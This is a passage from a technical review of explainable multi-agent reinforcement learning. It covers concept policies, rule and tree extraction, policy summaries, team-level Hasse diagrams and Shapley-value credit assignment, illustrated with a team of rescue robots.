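| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 78% | 86% |
| Physical robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the concepts greatly improved performance. That result may not carry over to other tasks, because the ordinary network was a weak baseline. It had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the attackers did. The expert had also chosen concepts that covered nearly all the information a defender needs. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the hard version without direction and distance, its win rate in the smallest game fell from 83% to 23%. The soft version never had those two concepts, which probably explains much of its worse performance.

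An operator corrects a concept by overwriting its predicted value, and the second part of the network acts on the new one. If robot 3's display read "no teammate near" while the map showed robot 2 approaching, the operator could change it to "teammate near" without telling robot 3 what to do. Corrections raised the physical robots' win rate from 25% to 95%, over 20 games each. A program made these corrections at every step using the true values, so the conditions were far better than an operator would have.

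Partial corrections were less reliable. On the physical robots, correcting only direction and distance gave a win rate of 80%. Also correcting the target and whether it was within reach lowered the win rate to 60%. Correcting reach, target and strategy, but not direction or distance, gave 20%, which is worse than correcting nothing. An operator who fixes the one error she can see may therefore make performance worse, so developers should test the corrections they expect operators to make.

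Grupen also overwrites concepts, but to find out what a team depends on. If false information about its teammates does not affect an agent's results, the agent was probably not using that information, and what looks like teamwork may be coincidence. In Grupen's cooperative tasks, this test separated teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently. Agents that coordinated relied heavily on which way their teammates were facing. Overwriting agents' concepts about themselves showed how lazy they were. In a game of capture the flag, one agent did worse only when given false information about the opposing attacker or its own flag, which identified it as the defender. If robot 4 idles, the same test might reveal it. A fall in the score is harder to interpret than an unchanged score, because false information can put a policy in situations it never met in training.

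All of this depends on an expert who knows in advance which facts matter. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), Sun, Sun and colleagues let training find the concepts instead. Each agent's concepts must contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent observed. After training, the researchers label each concept by the part of the reconstructed observation that changes most when the concept changes. In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, these agents did as well as or better than agents trained by established methods, and won over 90% of battles on one of the hardest maps. Performance on that map dropped sharply when the agents had only eight concepts, a list short enough for a person to take in easily.

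The evidence that people could use these concepts is thin. In one training run, concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy unit, but the number could mean something else in another run, so someone has to label the concepts again each time. Sun and colleagues support their reading of the agents' teamwork with plots and one example battle, in which the weight one agent gave to a teammate rose from about 0.50 to 0.54. That is a small change to base a claim about tactics on. The method also combines the concepts of all the agents while they act, so robots that cannot send messages to each other, like the four in the building, could not run it.

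### Copying a network's behaviour into rules

Other researchers leave the network in control and look for rules that describe its behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record what trained agents observe and do, and translate the observations into terms chosen by a person. A program then searches for a short set of logical rules that fits the recorded actions. For two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse, one rule was that a robot moves forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

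Anyone can read that rule, but the rules covered only part of what the robots did. Veronese and colleagues measure coverage by the activation rate, the share of the times an agent took an action in which the rules also called for it. For the full set of rules, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so an operator using them to predict a robot's next move would often have no prediction. The rate was higher for loading a shelf than for moving, probably because a robot can reach the same place by many combinations of turns. It generally fell when they applied the rules to larger warehouses. The rate can also overstate how well the rules match an agent's behaviour, because it ignores cases in which the rules call for an action the agent does not take. A rule to "always move forward" would score 100% for that action.

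The rules may be more useful to developers who want to compare policies. In a game where two agents defend a location against an attacker, the two defenders' rules differed almost as much from each other as from the attacker's, which suggests that the defenders had divided the work. The rules also kept changing after the team's score levelled off, so if a developer explains one version and releases a later one with the same score, the explanation may be out of date.

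Pixel screens and long lists of actions make readable descriptions even harder to produce. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tackles this problem for single agents in two Atari video games and a simulated moon landing. For the video games, a network condenses each screen into 16 numbers. ReShap then records the trained agent's choices over 1,000 games and fits a decision tree or a simple equation to them. It also calculates Shapley values, which estimate how much each number contributed to a choice by averaging its effect over all combinations of the others.

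In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the trees scored almost exactly as well as two of the original networks. In *Road Runner*, which has 18 possible actions, they scored 99% and 103% as well as two of the networks. (A third network in each game had learned to repeat a single action, so copying it was trivial.) In the moon landing task, a tree matched one network's choice in 78% of states but earned 46% of its return, while an equation matched the same network in 73% of states and earned 198% of its return. Unlike VIPER, ReShap learns only from states the network visits and does not weight them by how much a mistake would reduce the return, so a tree or equation can agree with the network in most states and still make errors in the ones that matter most.

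The video-game trees are also less readable than they look. Players can't interpret a test such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" because nobody knows what feature 13 represents. The printed trees also stop at a depth of three, whereas the scores come from the full trees. The tests in the moon-landing trees can be interpreted because they concern physical quantities such as the speed of descent.

Qian and colleagues conclude that their policies remain comprehensible, partly based on a study with 50 people. Participants received a *Ms. Pac-Man* tree and four game states, worked out which action the tree would choose in each, and then rated their trust in it. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took. This tests whether people can follow a path through a tree when given the numbers, not whether they can foresee what the agent will do in the game. The questions also match the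 tree poorly, since they list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000, while the printed tree begins with feature 13 and a threshold below 1. The study is therefore weak evidence that people understood the policy, and no evidence about teams.

### Analysing the network itself

Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should spend less effort on building or extracting readable policies and more on examining trained networks directly. They say that designs that are readable from the start can be too rigid for large networks and may miss behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. They also consider extraction methods like VIPER hard to scale to complex models. Direct analysis needs no change to the network and can begin during or after training.

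Three of the tools they recommend work on a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs:

- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one fact from the activations. It could test whether robot 3's network carries the information that robot 4 passed by ten steps ago. A successful probe shows that the information is there, though the policy may make no use of it.
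- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something they can name.
- Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the agent acts. If the agent then behaves differently, the pattern can affect its choices, which a probe alone cannot establish.

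Poupart and colleagues cite successes for these tools only outside multi-agent systems. Researchers have used probes to study AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess; sparse autoencoders to find meaningful features in language models; and steering to change which goal an agent pursued. Poupart and colleagues suggest using such tools on teams to group agents with similar roles, decode the messages agents invent, or make a swarm more cooperative, but they call these directions speculative. The work they describe on actual multi-agent networks mostly uses Shapley values to estimate each agent's contribution and measures how much the agents' policies differ. They also warn that direct methods can create illusions of understanding, and that researchers have no true explanation to compare the results with.

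Distilled trees and concept policies have a stronger record, because researchers have run them as the actual policies of small teams and measured the results. A developer who chose probes or steering for the rescue robots would also be researching the method itself.

### When each choice is reasonable

Developers can wait until after training to choose between readable policies and explanations. MAVIPER distils trained networks into decision trees, so developers can compare the two teams in the same missions. The rescue robots are good candidates because their sensors detect things people can name, such as rubble, fire and other robots, and they have only six actions. The comparison must replace all four networks at once, and it should include the missions with broken teammates and unfamiliar partners.

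If the trees perform as well, there is little reason to release the networks. If they perform worse, the choice depends on whether reading them prevents losses that testing would not. Suppose the tree team needs two more steps per mission, which lowers its score by 1 point. In the earlier example, robots that never gave up at the rubble lost an average of 1.5 points per stop if no operator stepped in. With one such stop per mission, the trees are worth using only if a developer who reads them finds the fault and recovers more than two-thirds of that loss. If ordinary testing would have found the fault anyway, the developers could program an alarm and keep the faster networks without losing any points. The case for trees is stronger when developers need a proof or expect to edit the policy by hand.

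A concept policy makes more sense if the robots rely on cameras, since people can't interpret a tree built on unnamed image features. This assumes that experts can name nearly all the facts a good decision requires and that the simulator can supply their true values. Zabounidis and colleagues tested their method only on simple numerical inputs, though they expect it to work for images. For operators, the main benefit is being able to correct a robot's understanding of its surroundings, so they need better information than the robot has and enough time to enter it. With ten seconds per step, an operator might make one or two corrections, and the tag experiments do not show that so few would help.

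Keeping the networks and explaining them afterwards is reasonable when every readable version loses too much performance, or when the agents' supplier will not retrain them. Developers can then use extracted rules and probes to look for possible faults, and check each one by running the network in the simulator. For example, if a rule predicts that robot 3 always waits for a partner, they can place the robot at the rubble in a thousand different missions and count how often it waits. They should do this before giving operators the rule as a guide to the robot's behaviour.

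## Summarising a team's behaviour and answering questions about it

An operator has no time to study a thousand simulated missions. She needs a policy summary, a compact account of what the robots generally do, and a way to ask about anything it leaves out. Researchers built most tools of both kinds for a single agent, and each tool answers a different question.

### Tools for a single agent

Video clips can show what an agent does when its choice matters most. The difficulty is choosing the clips, because most of any recording is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state *s* by its importance,

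*I*(*s*) = max*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which is the gap in expected return between the best and the worst available action. VIPER's weights measure almost the same thing, so the open corridor and the meeting at the rubble would again score about 1 and 18, and the clips would show the rubble. In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games, kept the five highest-scoring states and showed each one in a clip of 40 steps.

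Forty people then chose which of two *Ms. Pac-Man* agents should play on their behalf. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. With the selected clips, the odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. Opening clips misled people, possibly because the best agent took more risks early in the game. A variant of the method that avoids near-identical clips helped a second group of 48 people tell apart the two agents closest in ability. In both experiments, people's confidence often did not match their accuracy.

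HIGHLIGHTS is still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it among current methods, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with it. But HIGHLIGHTS measures importance using the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong if the agent is badly trained. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that agents of very different ability may also act alike in the most important states, which makes their clips look similar.

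In a team, the clips could also miss a deadlock. Suppose robot 3 is waiting at the rubble and no partner will ever come. Whatever it does in the next step, it then goes back to waiting, and the mission ends with about −3 points. The best and worst actions are almost equally good, so the importance is close to zero. The algorithm therefore leaves out a situation the operator needs to recognise.

An abstract policy graph shows what an agent is likely to do next, and after that. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build one from recorded steps. They sort the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them. They then repeatedly split the groups by whichever yes-or-no feature makes the most difference to the expected return, and stop when no feature makes much difference. The measure for a feature *f* is

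*I*(*f*) = (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × √(*p*₀*p*₁).

Here *q*₀ is the average expected return in states without the feature, *q*₁ is the average in states with it, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of those states. Suppose robot 3 waits in 100 recorded states. Half of them have a teammate in range, and the expected return averages 13 points in those states and 1 point in the rest. The averages differ by 12 points, so the measure has a size of 12 × 0.5 = 6, and the algorithm would probably separate waiting with a teammate from waiting alone.

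Each final group becomes a node in the graph. Each arrow between nodes has a probability, which the algorithm estimates by counting recorded steps. A reader can follow the arrows to predict a sequence of actions. The prediction is approximate because it assumes that the next node depends only on the current one, but a robot's next action may depend on something it passed ten steps earlier.

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influence the agent's current choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small region at a time and measure how far the network's output moves:

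*S* = ½ ‖*π*(*I*) − *π*(*I*′)‖².

Here *I* is the original image, *I*′ is the blurred copy, and *π* is the scores the network gives to the possible actions. The larger *S* is, the more the region matters. One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The researchers thought, from watching it play, that it was luring the opponent out of position. The maps showed that while it lined up the shot, its choices depended on little besides its own paddle, not even on the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise routine that worked only because this opponent was entirely predictable.

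Saliency maps are less useful to people without training. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports that users in earlier work found them hard to interpret correctly. The maps can also misrepresent what a policy relies on, so *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tests their fidelity.

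Reward decomposition shows which goals favour one action over another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues divide the reward into named parts and train the agent to predict each part separately. The expected return is the sum of the parts, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*), so the difference in expected return between two actions can be divided in the same way. In the earlier example, robot 3 could stay at the rubble as robot 2 arrived, or leave and spoil the mission. The 18-point difference between these choices over the whole mission divides as follows.

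| Part of the reward | Stay | Leave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims rescued | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Fire put out | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rubble cleared | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Time | −9 | −15 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | −3 | 18 |

When an action has both advantages and drawbacks, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the drawbacks combined. For example, if the advantages are worth 10, 6 and 2 points and the drawbacks total 7, the explanation would include only the 10-point advantage.

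The figures can mislead if the agent learns each part separately. An older training method did this in a small grid world, and the agent ended up pushing against a wall beside a treasure chest. It expected to collect gold elsewhere and still return for the treasure, although its actual behaviour would never take it to the gold.

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with that older method. They asked people to work out the priorities of several agents that drove on a motorway or played *Ms. Pac-Man*. Charts of the reward parts helped more than HIGHLIGHTS did, and combining the two helped further when an agent's priorities were close together. The charts showed the estimates that drove each agent's choices, but not necessarily the rewards it would go on to earn. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), reward charts had already helped non-experts understand an agent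 in a strategy game.

The table above is an example of a contrastive answer, which explains why an agent did one thing and not another. Other contrastive answers give the smallest change to the situation that would have changed the action, such as a teammate coming into range. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a method for whole plans, in which the user proposes an alternative plan and a program finds the step that would fail and the unmet condition that would make it fail. The paper argues that such methods suit teams badly, because the user would have to spell out what every robot observes and does, and the answer may not mention that a job needs two robots.

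### Why one summary per robot is not enough

Summarising a team by making a graph for each robot and putting the graphs side by side can give a false picture of the team's behaviour, even when every graph is accurate.

Suppose that in 100 missions, robots 1 and 4 clear the rubble together 45 times, robots 2 and 4 do so 45 times, and robots 1 and 2 do so 10 times. Robot 4 then works on the rubble in 90% of missions, and robots 1 and 2 in 55% each. If each robot's graph highlights that robot's most likely sequence of jobs, all three graphs will probably show work on the rubble. An operator would reasonably expect all three robots to work there together, although they never did. She might also conclude that robots 1 and 2 usually work together, although they are the rarest pairing.

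Separate graphs also leave out the order of events across robots. The operator can see that robot 1 puts out the fire before carrying a victim, but not whether the rubble has been cleared by then. To find out, she has to compare several graphs and guess how they fit together.

### Building one summary for the whole team

Boggess and colleagues' method for decentralised teams is designed to put this information in one diagram. The method assumes the robots share no clock, so the order of events is reliable only within each robot's own trace. But it also assumes robots that share a job finish it at the same moment, so a shared job links their separate traces.

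The table shows two missions by the rescue team. As before, A is the fire, B the rubble, C the victim behind the rubble and D the victim in the east room.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | A, then C | B, then C | D | B |
| Mission 2 | B, then C, then A | C | D | B |

For each mission, the method works as follows:

1. Reduce each robot's trace to the sequence of jobs it completed, which the program recognises from the robot's rewards and changes of state.
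2. Create a starting node and a node for each job, labelled with every robot that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from the starting node to each robot's first job, and from each of its jobs to the next.
4. Delete any arrow that a longer route already implies.

The result is a Hasse diagram, a graph in which a route from one job to another means that the first finished before the second. Mission 1 produces these routes:

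- start → A → C
- start → B → C
- start → D

The robots dealt with both the fire and the rubble before the first victim, but which of the two came first is unknown. Job D has no link to the other jobs because robot 3 did only that job and did it alone.

Mission 2 shows why the last step is needed. Robot 1's record gives start → B → C → A. Robot 2 did only C, so its record adds a direct arrow from start to C. The route through B already implies that arrow, so the program deletes it.

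Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes every robot's full sequence and that no route through the diagram contradicts any of those sequences. However, the order in which jobs happened can differ from the order in which they must happen. In mission 1, an arrow leads from the fire to the victim behind the rubble only because robot 1 happened to deal with the fire first. No arrow leads from the fire to the second victim, although robot 3 could not have reached the east room until the fire was out. Robots 1 and 3 never shared a job, so their records don't establish that order. A developer who reads the arrows as requirements would wrongly conclude that the fire must be dealt with before the first victim but not before the second.

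### Answering "when", "why not" and "what next"

The program compares many missions to find out which conditions a job depends on. Suppose an operator asks, "When do robots 1 and 2 carry out the victim behind the rubble?" The program takes the missions in which those two robots did job C and lists what was finished beforehand. A person has to specify which conditions are relevant, in this case the other three jobs.

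| | A finished before C | B finished before C | D finished before C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | Yes | Yes | Unknown, so counted as yes |
| Mission 2 | No | Yes | Unknown, so counted as yes |

The program counts unknown conditions as met to avoid overlooking a possible requirement, but marks them as uncertain. It then applies the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the shortest logical formula that covers a set of cases. The main step is to look for two cases that differ in a single condition. If the job happened in both, that condition is unnecessary.

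With mission 1 alone, there is nothing to compare, so the formula is "A and B and D". The program translates conditions that are certain as "must" and uncertain ones as "may", so it answers that A and B must be finished and D may need to be. In mission 2, robots 1 and 2 did C before anyone had put out the fire. The two rows differ only in A, so the program removes A and answers that B must be finished and D may need to be. This answer is better because the rubble blocks the way. The full answer also includes the requirement that both robots take part in C.

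D stays in the answer, although it has nothing to do with C. Further missions will remove it only if their records show that D came after C, for example because robot 1 did both. If robot 3 always does D and nothing else, the answer will still be "may", however many missions are recorded.

A "why not" question reverses the comparison. Suppose the operator asks why robots 1 and 2 don't do C when only A is finished. The program compares that situation with the two missions in which the robots succeeded. A is finished, so it cannot be the obstacle. B is unfinished but was finished in both successful missions, so the program answers that B must be completed first. D is also unfinished, but its place in the order is unknown, so the program adds that D may need to be completed first too.

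To answer "What do the robots do after C?", the program finds C in each diagram and follows the arrows that leave it. No arrows leave C in mission 1, and one leads to A in mission 2. D has no known order in either mission. The program therefore answers that the robots complete A next and may also complete D next.

This answer is wrong for mission 1, in which the fire was already out. The published algorithm collects the jobs that follow C in any of the missions, so it can list a job as certain even if that job followed C only once. In a warehouse test with 19 jobs, the answer to a similar question listed nine jobs as certain and eleven as possible, so at least one job apparently appeared on both lists. The share of missions in which each job came next would be more useful to operators.

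Whether an answer uses "must" also depends on which missions the program analysed. Suppose the robots do a job without a certain condition being met in 1% of missions. A sample of 100 missions has about a 37% chance of containing no such case, in which case the answer would wrongly present the condition as necessary.

The diagrams also show only finished jobs. If robot 3 waits alone at the rubble for a whole mission, its record is empty, and the diagram for that mission may show A and D but not the wait. Asking more questions about the rubble would not reveal the wait either, because the "when" algorithm uses only missions in which the job succeeded. Developers who use this method should count unfinished jobs separately and examine the traces of the missions in which they occurred.

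### What the tests found

Boggess and colleagues tested their method on teams in four simulated grid worlds. In the largest rescue task, nine robots had seven jobs. The diagram for one mission had eight nodes on average, while a set of separate graphs, one per robot, had 534.

That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because each diagram covers one mission, while the separate graphs cover everything the robots did over 100 missions. A diagram has one node for the start and one for each job, so seven jobs always give eight nodes. All 100 diagrams were different, so together they contained about 800 nodes, more than the graphs they were meant to replace. For future missions, Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In this task, no diagram was the most frequent, because each occurred in only one of the 100 missions.

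Answers to "when" questions were also shorter than those from a baseline that explained each robot separately and then merged the results. In the same rescue task, an answer contained 11 conditions, nine certain and two uncertain, compared with 54 from the baseline.

The exception was the warehouse, where four robots had 19 jobs and the answer contained 153 conditions that might or might not matter. Nobody could use a list like that. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots' independence. The diagrams had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, which means that each job had exactly one arrow leading to it. No job joined two separate sequences, so the records gave little evidence of the order in which different robots did their jobs. The method therefore works best for teams that often share jobs, unlike many warehouse teams.

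In the first user study, 20 participants answered six questions with the new summary and six with the separate graphs. The questions asked which robots could do a job, which were most likely to do it, and whether one job always came before another. Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summary (71%) and 3.1 with the graphs (52%). They took about as long with either. The researchers had converted the diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of rules about order, so participants never saw the diagrams themselves. They saw the three most frequent plans, each with its likelihood.

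Before they rated the two summaries, the participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly with each. Even so, they rated the new summary significantly higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the familiar flowchart style of the separate graphs.

The second study tested the answers to questions, using 21 participants and a mission with four robots and four jobs. Each participant answered two questions of each type with each method. Participants performed better with the new method on all three types. The average gain, divided by its standard deviation across participants, was 2.2 for "when", 3.0 for "why not" and 2.7 for "what next". Values above 0.8 usually count as large. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

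Part of that gain probably came from how the comparison was set up, because the baseline could not mark a condition as merely possible, yet at least one type of question offered "maybe" as an answer. Boggess and colleagues adapted both baselines from methods for single agents, since they found no existing method for decentralised teams. The gain over these baselines shows that people benefit from information about cooperation and uncertainty, but not that the new method is the best way to present it.

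The participants were also few and young, with average ages of about 23 and 24, and were recruited through university mailing lists. They answered a survey about still images of a grid, often after being told to rely on the explanation, whereas an operator has to watch moving robots while smoke distorts what the robots sense. The earlier sample requirement was to predict whether a partner would arrive, with 90% accuracy and within ten seconds. An average of 71% on easier questions, from people with no mission to supervise, leaves most of that requirement untested. A summary of finished jobs also gives no times, so the operator cannot use it to judge whether a partner will come within five steps.

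### Earlier methods that use joint records

Developers who simulate missions could avoid much of the uncertainty. A simulator can run all the robots on one clock and record whether D finished before C in each mission. If D finished before C in some missions and after it in others, the minimisation would remove D and leave only the rubble. "May" is accurate when robots in a real building keep separate records, but in tests before release it might only mean that nobody saved the simulator's timestamps.

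Earlier methods relied on joint records of this kind because they assumed a central controller. *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, 2025) presents these earlier methods and the decentralised method as parts of one research programme.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe each joint state by a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. They count how often the team moves from one state to another in recorded missions and find the most probable route from the start to the end. A route's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so if each step has a length of −log(probability), the shortest route is the most probable and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. The summary is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage at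 which jobs finish.

A team may rarely follow even its most probable route. In a task with four robots, that route passed through 23 states. If each of the 22 steps had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole route in only about 0.7% of missions.

The user study had 116 participants, more than the later studies. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation. Both showed the same sequence of events, so the improvement came from the presentation. Participants still rated the two about equally on most scales. The lower scores with the animation are a reason for caution about using video clips to explain teams, since viewers have to notice for themselves which robots are working together.

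The same study extended "when", "why not" and "what" questions to teams by adapting an earlier method for a single robot. Its main improvement was to filter out irrelevant robots and facts before the minimisation. Without the filter, the program might answer that a drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. Participants answered 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filter, compared with 2.3 without it. The filter also greatly reduced computation, which grows exponentially with the number of conditions. In a task with four robots, the unfiltered program failed to answer a "when" question within an hour, while the filtered one took about 31 milliseconds.

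However, the filter depends on an expert specifying in advance which jobs require cooperation, so an answer stating that the drone needs a ground robot's help partly repeats what the expert entered. If the agents have developed a convention that nobody knows about, the expert may filter out the facts that would reveal it.

The 2023 study by Boggess and colleagues added questions about the order of several jobs. A user sees one plan and asks why the robots don't follow another. The program writes the alternative as a logical formula, which for two events has the form

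P>0 [◇(*τ*₁ ∧ ◇*τ*₂)].

The formula means there is some chance that *τ*₁ will eventually happen and *τ*₂ will happen at that point or later. Each *τ* specifies a job and the robots that do it. A program called a model checker searches the recorded behaviour for a sequence that fits the formula. If it finds none, the method runs the policy again from the states that come closest to the requested plan, in case the sequence is possible but didn't occur in the earlier missions.

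If the plan still appears impossible, the method explains the plan's first failure, makes the smallest correction it can and checks the plan again. One user's plan had robots I and II remove an obstacle, robot I rescue a victim alone, and robots II and III then fight the fire. The first explanation was that the robots must fight the fire before they remove the obstacle. The plan still failed after that correction because robot I needed robot III's help to rescue the victim. The plan was possible only with both corrections.

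Checking a plan and explaining its failures took at most about two minutes in tests with up to nine agents. But the experiments used only ten extra runs per question, so a plan labelled "impossible" could be one that the team rarely carries out.

In a study with 88 participants, people answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with those of an adapted single-agent method. The older method explained only the first failure. In the paper's example, nobody could have worked out the right answer without the second explanation, so the size of the difference depends partly on how many questions required information that one group never received. The result still supports the practical rule that a contrastive answer should list every fault in the plan an operator proposes, because otherwise she may correct one fault and order a plan that still fails.

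All these methods require someone to define the jobs. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for patterns in the actions of four tanks in StarCraft. Its program stores recorded games in a network designed to model memory, groups similar actions over time and removes repetitions. It reduced one winning game of 254 steps to a table of 26 lines, such as "move north" or "attack enemy 1".

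In a survey, people watched games with and without these explanations and rated how clear, useful and satisfying the explanations were. Overall agreement that they were good was 87% for a simple battle and 83% for a longer mission. Participants did not have to predict what the tanks would do. The table would give them limited help with that, since a line such as "west, north" does not identify which tank went which way, and none of the lines gives a reason for the move.

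## Finding which agent caused a result or a failure

Even a complete record of which robot did which job doesn't show how much the team depended on each robot or which robot caused a particular mission to fail. The most useful robot over a thousand missions may still have caused the last one to fail.

### Dividing the team's score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payment among the players who earned it. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, use it to divide a team's reward among learned agents. The calculation supposes that the robots join the team one at a time in random order, and gives each robot the average amount by which the score rises when it joins. For a team *N* of *n* robots, the share of robot *i* is

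*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is a coalition, any group of robots that leaves out robot *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the coalition's score. The sum runs over all such coalitions, including the empty one. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of *S* have joined before robot *i*.

A simpler mission has three robots and no penalty for time. Robots 1 and 2 together clear some rubble and earn 6 points, though neither can do it alone. Robot 3 puts out a fire by itself and earns 2, so the team earns 8. The calculation for robot 1 is as follows.

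| Robots already present | Chance | Score before robot 1 joins | Score after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot 3 | 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Robots 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Robot 1's share is 6 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/3 = 3. Robot 2's share is also 3, and robot 3's is 2 because it always adds 2 points. Shapley shares always add up to the team's score, which is 8 points here. A robot that never changes the score gets nothing, and two robots that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares.

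A simpler approach is to remove one robot at a time from the full team. Without robot 1, the score falls from 8 to 2, a loss of 6. The loss is also 6 without robot 2, but only 2 without robot 3. These losses add up to 14, more than the team's score of 8, because the rubble counts in full for both of the robots that clear it. They therefore can't be used as shares of the score, but they do show how far it would fall if a robot broke down. For an operator who wants to know which robot the team needs most, the relevant figure for robot 1 is its loss of 6 rather than its share of 3.

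Shapley shares can expose lazy agents. Heuillet and colleagues studied six agents in a simulated orchard, where agents earn rewards by picking apples but kill a tree if they strip it bare. Five agents had nearly equal shares, while the sixth, which wandered around the map without picking anything, had a share close to zero. When the researchers removed the sixth agent, the team's reward stayed at about 450.

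### Cheaper estimates

A team of *n* robots has 2*ⁿ* coalitions: 16 for four robots, 512 for nine and more than a million for twenty. Since luck affects every mission, a developer also has to run each coalition many times. Heuillet and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per coalition for their exact values. At that rate, nine robots would need 512,000 episodes.

To reduce computation, they sample coalitions at random, run each one with and without the robot in question, and average the differences. With 1,000 samples per robot, nine robots need 2 × 1,000 × 9 = 18,000 missions. In a game where three equally fast predators chase one prey, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the error was 8% for the two faster ones and 53% for the slowest, whose true share was so close to zero that a small error became a large percentage. In the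 orchard, 1,000 samples for each of five agents took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, reduce the computation further. At every step, their program makes only one copy of the simulator per agent, has that agent do nothing in the copy, and subtracts the team's reward in the copy from its actual reward. The agent's importance is the average of these differences. The full Shapley calculation, by contrast, took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents. In simulated foraging and warehouse tasks, importance correlated strongly with both the Shapley values and the agents' individual rewards, which the agents could not see. The Shapley values ranked the agents somewhat more consistently.

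The shortcut is limited because it counts only the reward that arrives in the same step. If robot 4 helps to clear the stairwell, it gets credit for the 2 points the rubble is worth but none for the victim it has made reachable. A low score can also be misleading. Mahjoub and colleagues describe a simulated battle in which the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early and so earn nothing for the rest of the battle.

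Some teams of agents have no reward that a developer can measure. For these, *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Shapley value to measure how each agent's actions change its teammates' choices. In the paper's example, one agent steps on a key that opens a gate, and gets credit because its teammate becomes more certain to go through. The method needs only the agents' policies, but for *n* agents it takes *n* times as much computation as the ordinary Shapley value. Certainty is also an imperfect substitute for success, since a robot may be very certain about an action that fails, such as waiting at the rubble forever.

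### What an absent robot does

Every method that compares rewards needs a substitute for the missing agent's actions, because few simulators let a developer remove an agent during a mission. Heuillet and colleagues tried having the absent agent do nothing, act at random, or copy an action from a randomly chosen teammate. In the orchard, the values from doing nothing and from copying differed by 73.1 points on average, which is large given that five working agents splitting 450 points equally would have 90 each. The values from random and copied actions differed by only 20.5 points.

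To measure an agent's contribution, Heuillet and colleagues recommend making it do nothing rather than act at random, because random agents run into the edges of the map and kill trees, which lowers everyone's reward. But Mahjoub and colleagues point out that an idle agent can still block its teammates and appear in their observations, and some simulators have no "do nothing" action.

The choice of substitute would matter a lot for the rescue robots, because their convention is that a robot on the north side of the rubble attracts a partner. If a developer makes robot 3 idle there, a second robot may come and wait for no reason, which would make robot 3 seem more important than if it had idled at the entrance. The developer should therefore choose a substitute that matches a failure she expects, such as a robot breaking down halfway through a mission, and report that choice with the result.

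### Why contribution is not cause

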